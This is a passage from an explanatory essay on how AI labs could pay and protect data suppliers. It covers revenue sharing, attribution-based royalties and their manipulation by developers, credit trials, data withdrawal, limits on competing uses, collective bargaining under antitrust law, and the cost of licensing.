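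The model also leaves out outsiders who could sell the firm similar data. Suppose the firm could buy records elsewhere that yielded an AI worth 8 per job. If Ana and Ben refused, the firm would still have 16 instead of nothing. They would therefore split only the remaining gain of 12 with the firm and get 3 each, less than they earned before AI. Labs already use outsiders when they hire a company's former staff, so a group of workers at one firm may have little power over a lab.

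Workers' ownership wouldn't fix every harm from automation either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes that people who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts other firms' sales. A deal between one employer and its workers doesn't account for those losses. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa proposes that firms using workers' data to automate should pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. Nobody would have to work out whose records had mattered. But workers would still have a reason to hide what they know, because they would get the same income whether or not they shared it.

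### Terms a contract could add

Giving workers ownership of their records would probably take new laws. Suppliers and labs could already write other protections into their contracts.

| Term | Worry it addresses | Main cost to the lab | How a supplier could find a breach | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Losing sales to the model | Part of its income | Audit the income and the payment formula | Shutterstock's fund for contributors |
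| Credit | Losing recognition or promotion | Less secrecy about sources | Look for the missing name | A trial at a consulting firm |
| Inspection and withdrawal | Losing control of the data | Audits, and possibly retraining | Send an auditor to check training records | Deletion under Anthropic's book settlement |
| Limits on competing uses | Competition from the model | Profit from the uses it gives up | Watch for new products | Microsoft's limits on quoting HarperCollins books |
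| Long contract | A weaker position at the next negotiation | Payments after it has learned what it needs | Notice a missed payment | News Corp's five years with OpenAI |

### Sharing revenue

A revenue share lets suppliers gain when the model does well. Shutterstock, for instance, sells photographers' pictures and lets customers generate images with an AI trained on them. Its Contributor Fund pays the photographers for this use. *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which a well-designed scheme of this kind can lead every creator to share content voluntarily.

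However, a revenue share can cause creators to lose customers to the AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform with two creators, one better than the other. Suppose the weaker one needs $1,000 a year to stay, and would take her pictures out of the AI's training data if she left. Without a revenue share, the platform has to keep the price of creators' pictures low enough for her to earn $1,000 from sales. If her share of the AI's income covers the $1,000, the platform can raise that price and let the AI take all her customers.

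In this model, both creators are better off, customers are worse off, and a platform forced to share revenue makes less profit. The AI is no better than before, because both creators supply data with or without the revenue share. The share changes what keeps them on the platform. This result depends on the platform's AI needing their data and losing it when they leave, which is realistic for a licence that needs renewing but not for a lab that keeps its trained model. It also depends on equal shares, because a creator who adds little may leave if the platform pays according to how much each creator improves the AI.

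Paying by contribution also requires measuring it. One approach estimates how strongly each training passage influenced an answer and pays the owners of the top passages. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer can lower these payments without breaking any rule. They trained a small model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books and treated 15 as if their authors were owed money. They then trained it further in ways a lab might choose for other reasons, and measured the authors' share of each dollar with two attribution methods, TRAK and LoGra.

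| Further training | Authors' share by TRAK | Authors' share by LoGra | Accuracy at predicting the authors' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% |
| More training on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% |
| The same, plus slight unlearning of the free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% |
| The same, plus stronger unlearning of the free books | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% |

Both methods compare the adjustments a model would make to learn a passage with those it would make to learn the answer. Keating and colleagues think that once a model knows a passage well, it needs little further adjustment, so the passage scores low. Unlearning, which trains a model to forget something, instead moves the free books up the ranking.

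They argue that the developer got more value from the authors while paying them less, citing an AI judge that could more easily tell which book the model's writing resembled. But the model also became much worse at predicting the authors' text, and a lab would hardly damage a frontier model that badly to save on royalties. The first change, extra training on the authors' books, is more worrying in practice because it is an ordinary thing to do and it cut their pay by 7 to 9 percent.

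Another approach is to pay each source its *Shapley value*, which is the average of what it adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. Suppose either of two articles is enough to produce an answer worth $1. Each adds $1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each earns 50 cents. This avoids the problem Ana and Ben had, where each earned nothing because the other could replace them. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, pays publishers and other sources by estimated Shapley value. Like other payment by use, this works better for pages that an agent looks up than for training data.

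Royalties on training itself seem to be very rare. Jia and colleagues found no publicly disclosed terms that raise creators' pay with use, retraining or later revenue. They warn that people who are paid once and then dropped have no financial reason to maintain the data's quality or update its consent records. A one-off fee may therefore bring data forward but leave the lab with a dataset that nobody maintains.

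### Credit and part ownership

Some suppliers may want recognition more than money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that public acknowledgement may satisfy some of them, for example when a model uses their text to help with language rather than to provide information. Credit costs labs little money, but it conflicts with their secrecy. For example, a vendor can't publicly credit Katya for her work on a model if it won't tell her which lab she is working for.

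The trial by Cullen and Perez-Truglia should provide the first good evidence on whether giving people credit brings more data forward. The trial, registered in July 2026, involves a large consulting firm whose employees can create "AI coworkers", agents trained on their own knowledge. The firm planned to invite about 5,000 people in roughly 300 teams. Half the teams learn that creators will get recognition, better chances of promotion, and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The other half aren't offered these rewards or told about them. The main outcome is whether people sign up.

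The firm also tells a random half of employees that it may combine similar AI coworkers and, if so, will share any credit in proportion to people's contributions. It tells the rest that their AI coworkers will compete. Employees can make their decision depend on how many similar colleagues take part, which tests whether people stop holding back once others have revealed the same knowledge. Sign-up ended on 6 August, but the trial runs until July 2027, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

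Even a positive result wouldn't show which incentive persuaded people, because the trial offers recognition, promotion and portable intellectual property together. The result also might not apply to all employees. The researchers expect only 10 to 20 percent of invited employees to answer the survey, and those who do may be the ones most interested in AI.

*Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) shows that a worker may have her own reasons to train an AI. In the paper's model, a manager can see whether a job went well but not how hard the worker tried, so he pays a bonus for good results. Suppose effort costs her $10 and raises the chance of a good result from 40 to 80 percent. The bonus must be at least $25 to make effort worthwhile, which leaves her $10 ahead on average. If training her AI raises the chance of a good result to 60 percent without her effort and 90 percent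 with it, the bonus must rise to about $33, which leaves her $20 ahead on average. She gains because the AI often succeeds without her effort, which makes that effort harder to judge from the results. But if the AI gets too good on its own, the manager will stop paying for her effort.

Wu and Sundararajan suggest that workers who own part of the AI could have a reason to keep improving it, though the cost of arranging this and the difficulty of measuring contributions may cancel out the benefit.

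### Inspecting and withdrawing data

A right to withdraw is worth more if the supplier can find out where her data went. Ekelhart and colleagues describe how this gets harder as an organisation processes the data:

| What happens to the contribution | Can anyone trace it? | Can its owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system stores a copy | Yes, if the copies have labels | Yes, if someone can find every copy |
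| The system summarises it or infers something from it | Only with records of the sources | With difficulty, once it is mixed with other material |
| A model trains on it | Only approximately | Not reliably without retraining |
| A later model learns from the first one | Only with records covering both models | Removing the original may have no effect |

One proposal is to record each person's contributions as they are made, keep the methods a worker can take to another job separate from clients' secrets, and agree on a procedure for when she leaves. This could work for a lawyer's saved instructions and examples, but not for what a model has already learned from her.

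Methods that compute on data where it is stored could help with some of this. A simpler contract could let a supplier withdraw its data only from the next model. A lab that trains new models regularly could easily drop the data, but the old model would keep what it had learned.

Suppliers would struggle to check any of these promises themselves. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that what they can measure depends largely on what the lab discloses. An independent auditor could inspect the lab's records without revealing its secrets to a supplier that also deals with its rivals, but could only check the records the lab keeps.

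### Promises about competition and future pay

A limit on competing uses addresses a supplier's fear that a model will take its business. The insurer that expected to lose $3 million from leaks and misuse and $8 million from competition would not sell its files to a lab willing to pay at most $6 million. If the lab promised not to sell a claims-handling product, and the insurer believed it, the insurer would accept anything above $3 million. The promise might cost the lab $2 million in lost profit, but a deal would still be possible because the lab would pay up to $4 million.

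Such a promise is easiest to enforce against a separate product, such as a claims-handling service, because the insurer would notice if the lab launched one. But a general chatbot that had become better at claims would help rival insurers without a launch, and the insurer would find it very hard to prove that the files had caused the improvement. Competition regulators might also object to a promise that kept a possible rival out of the insurance market.

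Long contracts avoid the problem of tracing data, because a worker can check that she was paid without knowing what the AI learned from her. If the firm in the two-period model could guarantee her usual 5 in the second period, she would lose nothing by revealing everything, and both sides would earn as much as they did before AI.

Firms rarely promise workers a job for life because they can't guarantee one, and because a worker with guaranteed pay has less reason to work hard. A payment owed to a worker if the firm automates her job would cost less and still address her fear of losing it. Expert contractors have neither protection, and a lab can cancel their project after two days. Publishers do get licences that last several years, but they have no protection once those expire.

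### Bargaining together

Employees can negotiate jointly through a union, but independent contractors and publishers may break the law if they bargain together, because competition law generally treats them as separate businesses and bars them from agreeing on prices. The position paper *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* calls for "safe harbor" rules that would define which joint ventures are lawful. It argues that labs would benefit too, because people supply better data when they have a stake in the result and labs would know more about where their data came from. That is plausible, but a joint venture strong enough to deliver those benefits could also charge labs much more.

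In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate as a group with AI companies without antitrust liability. Without new legislation, such negotiations could raise antitrust concerns, according to *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. But the White House also said that the legislation should not settle when a lab needs a licence, so rights holders could be bargaining over a permission that labs might not need.

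*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that in late November the federal courts still hadn't settled whether labs need permission to train on copyrighted work. The US Justice Department sided with the labs on 1 September, when it asked the court hearing the *New York Times*' case against OpenAI to reject broad liability for such training (*Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security*, 2026). If labs win the right to copy published text without paying, joint bargaining will mainly help people who hold something labs can't copy, such as private files or work they haven't yet done.

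Europe has considered a stronger form of joint bargaining called extended collective licensing. One organisation negotiates for everyone in a category, including people who never joined, unless they opt out, which would reduce the problem of outsiders who sell separately. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* reports that Spain proposed such a scheme for AI in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but didn't explain how to do this for a model already on sale. A national licence would also cover only one country, and a lab that already had a direct licence might have to pay twice.

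Organisations such as ASCAP license songs on behalf of many songwriters. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that this arrangement doesn't transfer to training language models, for technical and economic reasons. One difference is that a lab can't list the books behind an answer the way a radio station can list the songs it played.

### What higher prices would do

Labs and their supporters have reasonable objections to paying for everything. Licensing each work separately would be very expensive even if the works themselves were cheap, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out in comments to regulators. If a lab needed 500,000 books and each licence took two hours of staff time at $50 an hour, it would spend $50 million on staff before paying any author. A collective licence would avoid most of this cost.

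Higher prices also favour the richest buyers. A $50 million licence is about a quarter of 1 percent of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, but it would take half the budget of a startup with $100 million. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*, which concerns models trained on scientific papers, warns that relying on licences could limit this work to a few well-funded institutions and make knowledge more expensive to access. It adds that academic researchers seldom earn money directly from their papers. Paying journal publishers may therefore do little to encourage scientists to write more.

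Public access is valuable because one more person can use an article without taking it from anyone else. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, an open commons gives the most people access but weakens the incentive to contribute, while individual ownership protects privacy but makes data hard to combine. The case for payment is therefore strongest for private records and for work that nobody will produce unpaid. Charging labs for old articles already on the open web wouldn't give them any data they lack, although the money might help a newspaper pay for new reporting.

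A fee set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to small developers than a fixed price, and a university that gave its model away would pay nothing. Large labs would pay the most, but they would also gain the most by attributing their income to products the licence doesn't cover.
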